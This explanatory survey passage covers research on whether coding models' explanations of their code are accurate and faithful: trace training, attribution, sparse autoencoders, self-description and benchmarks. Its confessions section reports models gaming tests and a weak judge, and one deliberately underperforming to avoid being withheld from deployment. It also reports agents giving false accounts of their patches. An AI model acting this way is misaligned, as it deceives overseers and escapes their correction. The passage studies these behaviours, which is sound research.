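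The results without traces are less favourable to the third view. If training had taught the model how programs behave, it should do well even without a trace to read. In that condition it fixed 40.8% of the bugs, up from 19.0% before training, but a version trained without traces fixed 44.1%, and its explanations were more useful to the smaller models. That version had the advantage of being tested in the condition it had trained in. Even so, much of the gain seems to have come from practice at repairing code, and traces seem to have helped mainly when the model could read them.

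Ding, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *SemCoder*, trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model to work out how code behaves when it runs. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training examples, which the researchers call monologues. A forward monologue goes through the code line by line for a given input and predicts the output. A backward monologue starts from an output and reasons towards an input that could have produced it. The researchers ran the code and kept only monologues that ended in a correct prediction.

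On CRUXEval, a test with short Python functions, the share of outputs predicted correctly rose from 41.2% to 65.1%. In a separate comparison on the same training programs, models trained on monologues made 63.5% of predictions correctly, while those trained on three formats of raw trace made between 50.6% and 55.6% correctly. Raw traces are always accurate, but monologues sometimes contain false statements. Ding and colleagues read a sample of monologues and found some that made wrong assumptions about the code but still reached the right result.

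In the running example, a monologue could pass the filter despite wrongly stating that a set keeps its items in the order they arrive. For the input [1, 2, 3, 2], this rule gives the correct output, [1, 2, 3], so the monologue would pass. For [3, 1, 2, 3], it gives [3, 1, 2], which is incorrect, so the monologue would fail. Ding and colleagues generated extra inputs for their programs, which gives more chances to catch such an error, but a monologue can still pass if the input doesn't expose it. The function in their own illustration returns the positions of the distinct values in a list, but one of its listed properties is, incorrectly, that the output contains the values too.

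They didn't show GPT-4o-mini the original task description when it wrote a monologue, so it couldn't just repeat the request. This may be especially useful for explanations.

### Code World Model and work in 2026

Meta trained its 32-billion-parameter Code World Model (CWM) on traces at a much larger scale. After training on 8 trillion tokens of general text and code, the model trained on another 5 trillion, 30% of which came from traces and from records of agents working on software projects. The traces covered more than 120 million Python functions. Another model rewrote many of them in ordinary English, and Meta's team discarded any description whose final output differed from the real one. This left 75 million descriptions of standalone functions. These descriptions can skip uninformative parts of a loop or mention a property that an operation preserves, so they resemble explanations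 more than raw traces do.

CWM predicts 94.3% of CRUXEval outputs correctly, and SemCoder predicts 65.1%. The difference doesn't isolate the effect of traces, because CWM is almost five times as large and had much more training of other kinds. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (Maimon, Yoran and colleagues, 2026) isolates that effect better by comparing the same base models trained with and without English descriptions of traces. With the descriptions, correct predictions on CRUXEval rose from 37.5% to 68.0% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 48.5% to 75.5% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

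The outputs of longer programs are harder to predict. On two sets of solutions to programming-contest problems, the released CWM predicted 57.7% and 68.6% of outputs correctly. Maimon and colleagues trained an earlier version of CWM both to solve such problems and to predict outputs, with a reward of +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. After this training, it predicted 80.2% and 86.5% of outputs correctly on the same two sets. A model trained this way can also check its own work by writing several programs, simulating each on the example tests and submitting the one it expects to pass the most. This raised the share of problems solved by up to 5.5 percentage points.

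A reward for the final output has the same weakness as SemCoder's filter, since false reasoning can reach a correct answer. *ExecVerify* (2026) therefore also rewards correct answers about intermediate steps, such as which branch the program takes or what value and type a variable has. For `dedupe([3, 1, 2, 3])`, a question might ask for the value of `result` just before the function returns. The model also learns to work backwards from an output to an input. It earns 2 points if running the code on its proposed input produces the given output, and none otherwise. For the output [1, 2, 3], the model would earn 2 points for proposing either [1, 2, 3] or [3, 2, 1], and the second input is hard to reconcile with the claim that `dedupe` keeps the order.

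Other work widens the range of program behaviour that models can learn. *CodeAlchemy* pairs 1.3 million programs in 14 languages with their traces. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) trains models to predict what a debugger would show after a command such as stepping into a function.

Predicting what a program does is useful even for an agent that can run code, because some code is incomplete, needs software that isn't installed or takes a long time to run. Maimon and colleagues mention a machine-learning benchmark on which a run can take nine hours. For `dedupe`, running the function is quicker and more reliable than predicting its result. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) measures prediction separately from the ability to run code by testing models without tools.

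*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of rewards for coding models, recommends that, where possible, good reasoning be rewarded only when the code works. This discourages good reasoning that leads to broken programs, but it also leaves some true explanations unrewarded. For example, if a model wrote `list(set(xs))` and correctly warned that the order might change, the code would fail a user's test that checks order, and the warning would earn no reward.

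### Reasoning about behaviour before writing code

If knowledge of behaviour improves code, it might help to have a model reason before it writes. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, describe the benefit with a formula from information theory:

I(Y; C | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C).

X is the request, C is the chain of thought, and Y is the code. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The formula shows how much, on average, knowing the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the code.

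Suppose a model writes `list(set(xs))` and `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))` equally often, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. In half of its chains of thought, it writes that sets lose the order, which makes the dictionary line 90% likely. In the other half, it writes that sets are the standard method, which makes the set line 90% likely. The remaining uncertainty is about 0.47 bits, so the reasoning provides about 0.53 bits of information, but the model still writes the correct dictionary line only half the time. Jin and colleagues interpret this information as being about the correct code, but when Y is the code that the model actually writes, it measures how strongly the reasoning and the code are linked, not whether either is right. It also can't be negative, so it can't represent reasoning that makes the code worse on average.

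Jin and colleagues found such reasoning in their experiments. They tested six models on six sets of Python problems and one set covering 12 languages, using measures such as the share of programs that passed all tests instead of calculating the information directly. Simply telling models to think step by step often lowered accuracy. Structured plans raised it by 5% to 12% on average and used far fewer tokens than long, reflective reasoning. But GPT-5-Mini wrote the structured plans, so the other models benefited partly from a stronger model's help. When the researchers kept the template the same and changed only the writer, GPT-5-Mini's plans led to 7.5% higher accuracy than those of a model with 7 billion parameters, and poor plans could be worse than no plan.

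Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution*, examined 7,955 records of coding agents working on real software issues and found reasoning about runtime behaviour in 67% of the records. Agents resolved 69.8% of issues when they reasoned this way and 50.8% when they did not. This is only a correlation. The records come from different models and agent designs, and a better agent might both reason more and fix more issues. Issue difficulty probably doesn't explain the gap, since agents reasoned about code somewhat more often on harder issues.

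Liu and colleagues then tested the effect by building DeskCheck, which instructs an agent to reason about behaviour at four stages. The agent simulates likely paths through the code to locate the fault, simulates its patch, checks the patch against each requirement, and works out inputs and expected outputs for tests. On 731 issues from the benchmark SWE-bench-Pro, this table compares DeskCheck with the agent designs it builds on:

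| Model | Issues resolved without DeskCheck | With DeskCheck |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 54.7% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 53.1% | 59.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.8% | 51.2% |

DeskCheck also divides the work among separate sub-agents, which might have helped by itself. To check this, Liu and colleagues removed the reasoning, kept the rest of the system, and tested it on 100 issues with MiniMax-M3. It resolved 53%, the same as the ordinary agent. Restoring the reasoning one stage at a time raised this to 56%, 58%, 61% and finally 68%. The smaller gains are two or three issues each and could be chance. The largest came from the last stage, where the agent turns its predictions into tests and runs them, so part of the benefit comes from combining prediction with real execution.

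Simulation was most useful when a test was hard to set up. In one case, a function had to raise an error if a program's parent process called it. The ordinary agent spent 14 steps trying to test this, gave up and submitted a faulty patch. DeskCheck's agent began with the same patch, simulated a call from a parent process, noticed that no error would occur and corrected the condition.

The simulations may often have been wrong. DeskCheck reported that patches violated the requirements in 804 cases across the three models, and the repair step dismissed 262 of these reports as false alarms. Liu and colleagues leave the correctness of the simulations to future work. A higher share of resolved issues therefore doesn't show that the agents described the code's behaviour correctly, or that their written reasoning caused their patches. DeskCheck also uses only prompts, so its results support using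 knowledge of behaviour but not any particular way of training models to acquire it.

### Correct inside, wrong in the text

The third view assumes that a model that has learned what a program does will also describe it correctly. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, found a case where this assumption fails. They trained small models to read code, write an explanation and then give structured labels, such as time complexity (how running time grows with input size). A checker supplied the correct labels.

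During training, a simple classifier read the model's internal states over the explanation, averaged them and tried to predict the correct labels. Training minimised

L = L_LM + λ_claim × L_claim + λ_cons × L_cons,

where L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token, L_claim is the loss for the structured labels, L_cons is the classifier's loss, and each λ is a weight. In the main experiment on code, the classifier reached 98.6% accuracy, compared with 28.6% without the extra loss.

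The explanations were still wrong. Given selection sort, which repeatedly moves the smallest remaining item into place, a model correctly labelled the running time as O(n²), meaning it grows with the square of the list's length. But its explanation was that the code "computes the sum of a list with a single pass" in O(n) time. In a controlled run with GPT-2, only about 18% of the explanations gave the right time complexity, while random guessing among the three possible answers would be right 33% of the time.

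The training objective allowed this because the classifier did not test whether the words were correct. The model can satisfy L_cons by copying information about the code into its internal states over the explanation, whatever the explanation says. The words depend on L_LM, which rewards the model for reproducing the explanations in its training data. Ananthula and Kumarappan had deliberately paired each program with a mismatched explanation, so the model learned to describe the wrong algorithm. The mismatch may also explain why the result was worse than chance, since an explanation taken from another program will often describe an algorithm with a different time complexity.

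Ananthula and Kumarappan raised λ_cons, the weight on the classifier's loss, from 1 to 10,000, but the accuracy of the explanations stayed between 20% and 30%. The classifier was already perfect after one pass through the data, so its loss was close to zero and multiplying it had almost no effect.

They conclude that the problem is the objective, not the model's capacity, because GPT-2 did equally badly with or without earlier training on ordinary text. Both versions had 124 million parameters, though, so the comparison tests the effect of earlier training, not size. The argument about the objective still applies to models of any size, since a loss that doesn't depend on the words can't ensure that they are true. But the 18% figure can't be assumed to hold for CWM, which is more than 250 times as large and was trained on descriptions of the right programs. A larger model might also be able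 to detect that the mismatched explanations were wrong, though training on enough of them could still teach it to write them.

The result therefore does not directly test NExT, SemCoder or CWM. SemCoder and CWM learn to write out what happens when code runs, so the ordinary token-prediction loss applies to the descriptions themselves. NExT trains on explanations of the right bugs, although its filter checks only the fixes. The experiment does undermine the inference that a model that represents a program's behaviour will also describe it correctly.

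Ananthula and Kumarappan suggest reinforcement learning in which a checker scores the model's written claims. This would train the model's explanations, but only the parts that the checker scores. In the selection sort example, the structured labels were already correct, so a reward based only on the labels would have given the answer full marks without correcting the false explanation.

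## The case for explanations that report the model's own computation

A model that has learned exactly how sets behave could describe `list(set(xs))` correctly and still give a false reason for writing it. On the fourth view, "why did you write it this way?" is a question about causes, so only an account of what produced the code can answer it.

Knowing why a model wrote a piece of code helps predict what it will write next, even when the code is right. Suppose a user wants to count the distinct customers in a list and gets `list(set(xs))`, which passes every test. If the model chose a set because the order didn't matter, it will probably write something else for a user who needs the order. If it chose a set because the request contained the word "duplicates", it will write the same line for a user who uses that word but needs the order, and that user will get a faulty program. Khati, Velasco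 and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, point out that accuracy scores alone cannot show whether a model reaches correct code through patterns that don't generalise.

### Finding the tokens that were enough

Khati and colleagues built CodeQ, a system for input attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For each token a model writes, CodeQ looks for a small set of earlier tokens that is enough for the model to predict it. It starts with an empty input, tries adding each available token, and keeps the one that most raises the probability of the token it is explaining. It repeats this until the model again predicts that token. CodeQ doesn't check every possible set, because that would take too long, so the set it finds may not be the smallest.

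In the running example, suppose the model has written `list(` and the next token is `set`. Adding "duplicates" to the empty input might raise the probability of `set` to 40%, and then adding `list(` might raise it to 70%, enough to make it the most likely token. The search would stop there, without adding the word "order". That would count against the explanation that the model chose a set to keep the order.

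Real results are harder to interpret. In one of the paper's examples, the tokens that led the model to predict `else` were "Python", "if", "If", a line break, "self", "context" and "=". A programmer would expect the "if" but probably not the others. CodeQ therefore assigns each token to a programming category, such as conditionals, loops or punctuation, and combines the results from many outputs.

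Khati and colleagues applied CodeQ to 400 Python prompts, with 30 trials each, using a small model with 110 million parameters. They conclude that the model relies much more on surface syntax than on program logic. For one kind of prompt, punctuation appeared among the selected tokens about 36,600 times per trial, conditionals 328 times and loops 261 times. But these counts do not adjust for punctuation being far more common in code. CodeQ assigned loop tokens a higher median influence (0.092) than punctuation (0.058).

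The evidence for the categories is also weak. Grouping tokens into categories reduced the entropy of the results by 46% to 52%, and Khati and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the categories capture real structure. But merging outcomes never increases entropy, and even arbitrary groupings can reduce it. For example, four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 2 bits, and sorting them into any two pairs leaves 1 bit.

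In a survey, 37 researchers and students looked at CodeQ's explanations of ten outputs. For code completion, 78% found the explanations informative, but only 52% found the diagrams easy to read. Most (84%) thought CodeQ would help them interpret a model's output, while 56% thought it would help with debugging. The survey didn't compare CodeQ with another method or have anyone use it for a task, so it measured opinions, not whether the explanations helped.

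Participants also marked the tokens they thought were responsible for an output. Khati and colleagues measured the overlap with CodeQ's choices by dividing the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.306 for Java tests written by a second model, but only 0.074 for Python code. Two sets of seven tokens that share one token would score 1/13, or 0.077. Khati and colleagues conclude that the models reason differently from developers, but this follows only if CodeQ finds the tokens that really caused the output.

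### Testing an attribution

Researchers usually test an attribution by erasure, removing the tokens it marks, or by removing everything else. Let x be the input, r the marked tokens and y the model's output. The two standard measures are

comprehensiveness = P(y | x) − P(y | x without r)

sufficiency = P(y | x) − P(y | r).

A faithful attribution should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the tokens it marks as important should make the output less likely. Its sufficiency score should be low, because the marked tokens alone should support the same prediction with little loss of confidence (*Towards Transparent AI*, 2025).

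Suppose `set` has a probability of 0.8 given the full request. One attribution marks "duplicates" and `list(`. The probability is 0.2 without them and 0.7 with only them, so comprehensiveness is 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.1. Another attribution marks "order". The probability is still 0.8 without that word and only 0.05 with only that word, so the scores are 0 and 0.75. The second attribution does much worse on both measures, though it may look more sensible to a programmer.

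CodeQ searches for sufficient tokens, so it should do well on sufficiency by design. But the tokens it finds aren't necessarily the only possible cause. "Remove" and `xs` might also have been enough, in which case the model would still write `set` without "duplicates".

Roy, Roy and Roy (2026), in *How Faithful Are Post-hoc Explanations for Transformer-Based Software Models?*, used both measures to compare seven attribution methods on four models for software tasks. They describe existing methods as often unstable or inconsistent on code. The seven included their own method, CoScoreX, which scores tokens by comparing an input with similar examples and with examples from the opposite class. They found it competitive with the others, stable across models, and particularly good at finding small sufficient sets. The results moderately support CoScoreX, but its designers ran the comparison, and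 they acknowledge that tests based on hiding tokens have limits.

Code with missing tokens is unlike the model's training data, so if the probability of `set` falls, the missing token may have mattered, or the gap may have disrupted the model's prediction. Khati and colleagues reduce this problem by first training the model on inputs with about half the tokens missing. But CodeQ then explains the retrained model, which may work slightly differently from the original.

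### Comparing models with programmers' eye movements

People might find models easier to understand if the models attended to the same parts of code as programmers. Li, McMillan and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do in *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?*, using eye-tracking data from 27 programmers who read Java methods and wrote summaries of them. Six language-model setups, including GPT-4 and Code Llama, summarised the same 68 methods. The researchers measured how often and how long the programmers looked at each part of the code. For the models, they used SHAP, which estimates how much each token affects the output by hiding different combinations of tokens.

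They found no general relationship between where the models focused and where programmers looked. For any pairing of a model with a measure of human gaze, at most 22% of the methods showed a statistically significant correlation, and some of those correlations were positive and others negative. Any two models correlated significantly with each other on 85% of the methods. Models whose focus was closer to the programmers' did not write better summaries. Giving GPT-3.5 examples of human summaries made its summaries more like the human ones but did not bring its focus closer to that of people.

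Other researchers have found some overlap between what models and people focus on, Paltenghi and colleagues for a model answering questions about code and Huber and colleagues for models repairing bugs. Both used attention weights, numbers inside a transformer that control how much each token draws on the others. Li, McMillan and colleagues therefore acknowledge that SHAP may be the wrong way to measure a model's focus, or that models and people may really summarise code differently.

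Agreement with people is evidence that an attribution is plausible, but even strong agreement would not show that it is faithful. A method that always marked function names and comments might match programmers' eye movements well, but it would give the same result for every model, including one that ignored comments. The lack of agreement also doesn't show that SHAP is unfaithful, since the models may use different parts of the code than programmers do. If a model wrote `set` because of the word "duplicates", a faithful attribution would mark that word even if every programmer looked at "order".

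### Features inside the network

Attribution identifies parts of the input but not what the network does with them. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked inside Gemma-2-2b, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, for features related to whether its code would work. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an internal state as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Its training minimises

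‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features),

where x is the original state, x̂ is the version rebuilt from the features, and λ controls how strongly training favours using fewer of them.

Tahimic and Cheng gave the model short Python problems with three tests each and recorded its internal state just before it began to write code. They looked for features that were more active before failures than before successes, or the reverse. The feature that best predicted failure caught 98.5% of failures, and 70.3% of its warnings were right. These two figures combine into an F1 score of 0.821, which Tahimic and Cheng call reliable error detection.

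But the model solved only 29.9% of the problems, so a detector that warned about every program would catch all the failures and be right 70.1% of the time, for an F1 score of 0.824. The weakness is clearer on another of the paper's measures: the feature ranks a failed program as more suspicious than a successful one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

They also intervened, which gives better evidence about causes. They chose a feature that was active more often before correct code and added its direction to the model's internal state:

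new state = old state + α × feature direction,

where α sets the strength. This fixed 4.04% of the incorrect programs but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. On 1,000 problems with the original success rate, that would mean about 28 repairs and 44 new failures. One repaired function was supposed to count the characters in a string but had returned zero for each. With the added feature, the model wrote a loop that counted them.

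Next, they changed the model's weights so that it could no longer write this direction into its internal state. This broke 83.6% of the programs that had been correct, compared with 19.0% for an unrelated feature. The model often wrote comments or nothing instead of code. The feature therefore seems necessary for writing code, but that doesn't make it a representation of correctness. It directly promotes spaces, tabs and comments, so part of its role may be to help the model start writing code in the usual format.

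Knowing that feature 11225 in layer 16 was active would not help a developer much. At best, a better version of the failure detector could warn that a program needs review. The features here concern whether code works, so the detector would not explain why the model preferred one line to another, for example that it chose a set because of a particular word.

### Training a model to describe its own computation

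Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried to get such information in words. They used interpretability experiments to produce the right answers, and then trained models to give those answers when asked. Their questions covered three subjects:

- what kinds of input activate a given internal feature, with existing labels for the features as the answers
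- how the output would change if part of the internal state came from a different input, an experiment called activation patching
- how the output would change without part of the input.

For the third, they added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and asked whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. For code, one could ask whether the model would still write `list(set(xs))` if the request did not mention order.

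Before this training, the model Qwen3-8B almost always predicted that the hint would make no difference, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the hint changed about half the answers. Training greatly improved its predictions. The table shows how often a prediction was right about both whether the output would change and what it would be.

| Who predicts Qwen3-8B's behaviour | Activation patching | Removing a hint |
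|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 5% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 54% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 64% | 83% |

Qwen's advantage over Llama suggests that a model can use its own internal states to describe itself, which ordinary instruction tuning does little to encourage. A model need not be identical to the one it describes, though. Two closely related models described the features of Llama-3.1-8B about as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. A much larger related model, with 70 billion parameters, did worse on most measures.

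The descriptions are limited by the quality of the experiments behind them. The feature labels were imperfect, and on one measure the trained model's descriptions slightly outscored them. The researchers also kept the original model fixed and trained a copy to explain it, so the copy describes the original rather than itself after training. They did not test explanations of code, where an answer may be hundreds of tokens long. They advise checking such self-descriptions against more rigorous methods whenever the stakes are high.

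### Confessions

In *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report its own misconduct, without first establishing what caused the misconduct. The model answers a request and then writes a separate report, called a confession. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and mentions any uncertainties. A second model scores the confession only for honesty. Admitting to cheating does not reduce the reward for the original answer, so the reward creates no incentive to hide it.

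The model that scores the confession judges whether the account is convincing and supported by evidence, without having a list of what really happened. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that this should still favour honesty, because telling the truth is usually easier than constructing a good lie. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem but a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Cheating then earns more reward for the code on average. Denying the cheating in the confession might also work half the time, but the model can instead admit it and show how it tricked the tests. If the scoring model accepts that evidence more than half the time, admitting the cheating earns more reward than denying it.

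In one experiment that supports this argument, a model had to write sentences with exact numbers of words, and a weak judge scored both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. During the same training, its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all of these failures.

Across OpenAI's tests, the probability that the model broke an instruction and did not confess was 4.4%. This figure depends on both how often the model misbehaves and how often it then fails to confess. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those. Most missed confessions came from confusion rather than deception, which limits how useful confessions are for explaining code. A model that wrongly believes sets keep their order can honestly report that `list(set(xs))`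 meets a request to remove duplicates while preserving order.

Confessions also describe a model's actions better than its motives. In one test, a model could avoid being withheld from deployment by deliberately scoring below 50%. After training, it often admitted that it had given wrong answers but did not explicitly give this motive. Barak and colleagues also tested whether confessions could reveal the influence of a hint or bias, and in many cases a monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the chain of thought. They had not yet tested whether a model reports more accurately on its own answers than on another model's, which would help show whether confessions draw on the internal states behind the answer.

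### Writing the code and explanation from the same reasoning

Another approach changes what the explanation can depend on. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes systems that predict and then explain, explain and then predict, or do both jointly. Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, developed a joint method. The model first writes a short piece of reasoning r, then uses it separately to write the answer and the explanation. For code, the probability would be

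P(r | x) × P(c | x, r) × P(e | x, r).

The explanation e does not depend on the code c, so it can't be a justification fitted to the code afterward. If r contains "order matters, use a dictionary", both the code and the explanation can follow from that decision.

Cahlik and colleagues tested the method on simpler tasks where they knew the right sequence of decisions. In one task, five models learned to imitate a decision tree, which sorts inputs into two classes through a series of yes-or-no questions. The table gives the range across the models. An explanation counts as correct here if it ends with the right class.

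| Result on the decision tree | Without shared reasoning | With shared reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 45–52% | 72–88% |
| Correct explanations | 98–100% | 72–88% |
| Answer and explanation agree | 44–51% | about 100% |

Without shared reasoning, the model's explanations went through the tree step by step and nearly always reached the right class, but its answers were no better than guesses. With shared reasoning, the answers improved, but the explanations were correct less often because both now repeated any mistake in the reasoning. The explanations did become better evidence of how the model reached its answers.

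Agreement alone doesn't show that the reasoning caused the answer, so the researchers randomly reversed decisions in one model's reasoning. Almost all the changes appeared in both the answer and the explanation. This is good evidence that the model used the reasoning, but not of how it produced the reasoning. A short plan also leaves open many choices about the code. If r contains only "remove the duplicates", the model may choose between a set and a dictionary while writing the code, and a separately written explanation would have to be a guess about which it chose and why.

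### Matching descriptions to behaviour

All these methods need something to compare the explanation with. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, propose using the model's own behaviour on related inputs. They define a function φ that is 0 when a set of responses is consistent and −1 when it is not, and they suggest training the model to maximise

L + λ × E[φ],

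where L is the usual training objective, λ is a weight, and E[φ] is the average consistency. Suppose the model claims, "I used a set because you didn't ask me to keep the order." That implies that it would write something else if the user did ask. A researcher can make that request, and φ is −1 if the model still writes `list(set(xs))`.

The consistency objective requires no human explanation and no full account of the network, but it tests only whether a model's description predicts its behaviour. A model could also become consistent in useless ways, for example by making its descriptions too vague to contradict. Pres and colleagues therefore recommend combining the objective with training for helpfulness. They also acknowledge that the objective might make models worse at tasks that require flexibility.

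Consistency doesn't ensure correctness either. A model could generate the explanation "when you need the order, I use a set, because sets keep it" and always use a set in those cases. The explanation would describe the model's habit accurately, but it would be wrong about Python, because Python sets don't preserve order. Training can also change the model's behaviour to match its explanations, rather than changing the explanations to match the behaviour. That might improve the model's future code, but it wouldn't make the explanation of its earlier code true.

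### Using partial accounts as checks

Critics can object that these accounts are too partial and too hard to read to serve as explanations. An account that names seven tokens behind the word `else`, or one active feature among thousands, leaves out most of the computation. A complete account would be worse, because nobody could read it. Jacovi and Goldberg's doubt that explanations can be perfectly faithful applies here too.

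A defender of the fourth view can reply that developers don't have to read these accounts. The model can generate an ordinary explanation in English, and software can run the erasure test on the causes listed in it. Suppose the explanation is that the model used a dictionary because the user asked to keep the order. If the dictionary line appears in 90 of 100 answers with that phrase in the request and 15 of 100 without it, the phrase affected the model's choice. This test doesn't require access to the network's internal states, so outsiders can also run it on closed commercial models.

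The same check can also find causes that an explanation omits. If attribution suggests that a comment elsewhere in the project affected the code, the software can remove the comment and generate the code again. If the code changes and the explanation didn't mention the comment, the explanation is incomplete, even if the code passes all its tests.

Such checks can miss redundant causes. If the request and a project comment both contain instructions to keep the order, removing either one may change nothing because the other remains. The software would have to remove both to detect their effect, and the number of combinations to test doubles with each additional possible cause.

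## How accurate code explanations are, and whether better coding models explain better

An explanation can correctly identify what led a model to write a line of code and still be wrong about what the line does. Such errors might become rarer as coding models improve, since a model that knows how sets behave, for example, should both write better code and describe it better. But explaining code might be a partly separate skill. Developers mostly test and reward the code, so it could keep improving while the explanations stay unreliable until someone works on them directly.

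If models write false explanations only because they are weak at coding, the models that repair the most bugs should also explain their repairs best. If explaining is a separate skill, strong coding models will still write many false explanations, and a change aimed only at the explanations should improve them. Testing these predictions requires measuring how accurate the explanations are.

### Rating lines and rebuilding code

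The most direct way to measure the accuracy of an explanation is to have people mark each statement as true or false. In 2022, Sarsa and colleagues did this for line-by-line explanations by Codex, an early OpenAI code model, and found that about 67% of the line explanations were correct. If errors were independent, only about 2% of ten-line explanations would be entirely correct (0.67¹⁰), though errors probably cluster in the harder programs.

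A count of correct lines gives every line equal weight. Suppose a model explains the function `dedupe` in three lines: `set(xs)` removes the duplicates, `list(unique)` turns the result into a list, and the function returns the items in their original order. The first two lines are true and the third is false, so this explanation also scores 67%, even though the third line is the one the user most needs to be right. The count also doesn't penalise omissions.

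Automatic scores avoid the cost of human raters. Many, such as BLEU, measure how many words and phrases a text shares with a human-written reference. *Beyond Lexical Similarity* argues that such scores do not directly measure whether documentation is good enough to write correct code from. These scores can also miss plain falsehoods, because a true sentence and a false one may differ by a single word, as in "The function does keep the order" and "The function does not keep the order".

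HumanEvalExplain, a benchmark from 2023, measures usefulness more directly. A model explains a short working function, then has to rebuild it from the explanation alone, and tests check whether the new version works. *Beyond Lexical Similarity* proposes a similar test for documentation.

The score depends on how well a model explains code and how well it writes code from an explanation. If 90% of a model's explanations are good enough and it can turn 60% of good explanations into working code, it scores about 54%. A model with the two figures reversed gets the same score. The test is therefore a poor way to find out whether better coding models explain better, because a better coding model will tend to score higher even if its explanations are no better.

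Like NomNom's check on function names, the test can also accept a false explanation. If a model wrongly says that `list(set(xs))` keeps the order, the function rebuilt from that explanation probably will keep it, and will pass tests of what the user wanted. HumanEvalExplain mostly avoids this problem by using functions that work, but explanations matter most when the code might be wrong.

### Questions that only the explanation can answer

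*ExplainBench* (Pan, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures whether a reader who sees only the explanation can correctly answer questions about the code. Its bugs come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. 93 professional developers checked these problems for clear descriptions and fair tests (*UTBoost*, 2025). A coding agent's patch succeeds on SWE-bench Verified if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking those that already passed.

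Sina's *AI代码助手频繁"说谎"* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, says the questions are multiple choice and cover four subjects. Each is about either the intended behaviour or the actual behaviour after the agent's patch, and about either the whole program or one place in the code.

Suppose `dedupe` should keep the order of its list but returns `list(set(xs))`. An agent changes this to `sorted(set(xs))` and explains that the function now removes duplicates and keeps the order. For [3, 1, 2, 3], the function returned [1, 2, 3] before the patch and still does. Questions in the style of ExplainBench might then be:

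| Subject | Question | Right answer | Answer that the explanation suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour, whole program | What should `dedupe(xs)` equal in this test? | The distinct items in order of first appearance | The same |
| Actual behaviour, whole program | Does the test pass before and after the patch? | It fails both times | It fails before and passes after |
| Intended behaviour, local | What should `result` be for [3, 1, 2, 3]? | [3, 1, 2] | The same |
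| Actual behaviour, local | What does the patch change `result` to? | Nothing changes | [3, 1, 2] |

The explanation leads to two right answers and two wrong ones, so it scores 0.5. It describes the goal correctly but gives a false account of what the patch does.

The researchers determine the correct answers by running code. For the whole-program questions, they use property-based tests like the ones Kang and colleagues generated with AutoCodeSherpa. They confirm that each test fails on the faulty program and passes on the developers' fixed version. To ask about intended behaviour, they hide the test's central condition and have the reader choose it from a list. To ask about actual behaviour, they show the whole test and ask for its result, such as a pass or an error at a particular line.

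For the local questions, the researchers compare execution traces of the program before and after the developers' fix, find where its behaviour changes, and ask what value an expression should have there. To cover actual behaviour, they ask what the agent's own patch does to such values, and include "no effect" as one of the options.

Every question also has an option for when the explanation does not contain enough information. If the reader chooses it, the explanation was too vague, whereas any other wrong answer means the explanation was probably misleading. The distinction matters to developers because they can notice missing information more easily than false information.

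The reader is GPT-5-mini, a weaker model that Pan and colleagues chose so that it would have to rely on the explanation instead of working out the answers itself. Two researchers also answered 40 of the questions, with a third settling disagreements. Their answers agreed with the model's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.7, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is good agreement, but some scores may still be wrong.

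Of the 500 problems, 297 were usable. In 13 of the others, the developers' own patch failed the tests. In 67, recording a trace changed how the program ran. Some traces were too large to process; the largest was 70 gigabytes. Pan and colleagues found no statistical evidence that excluding these problems had biased the results.

### The agents' scores

The five agents were OpenHands, trae-agent, Lingxi, refact and mini-SWE-agent. Sina gives both scores for three of them. The explanation score is the share of questions that the reader answered correctly.

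| Agent | Bugs repaired | Rank for repair | Explanation score | Rank for explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trae-agent | 82% | 1 | 0.558 | 4 |
| OpenHands | 73% | 4 | 0.597 | 1 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 59% | 5 | 0.435 | 5 |

Lingxi and refact must hold second and third place in both rankings. Depending on their order, the rank correlation between repair and explanation is 0 or 0.1, so the agents that were best at repair were not generally the best at explanation. But five agents are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship. OpenHands and trae-agent also differ by only about four questions in a hundred, and the same agent was worst at both repair and explanation.

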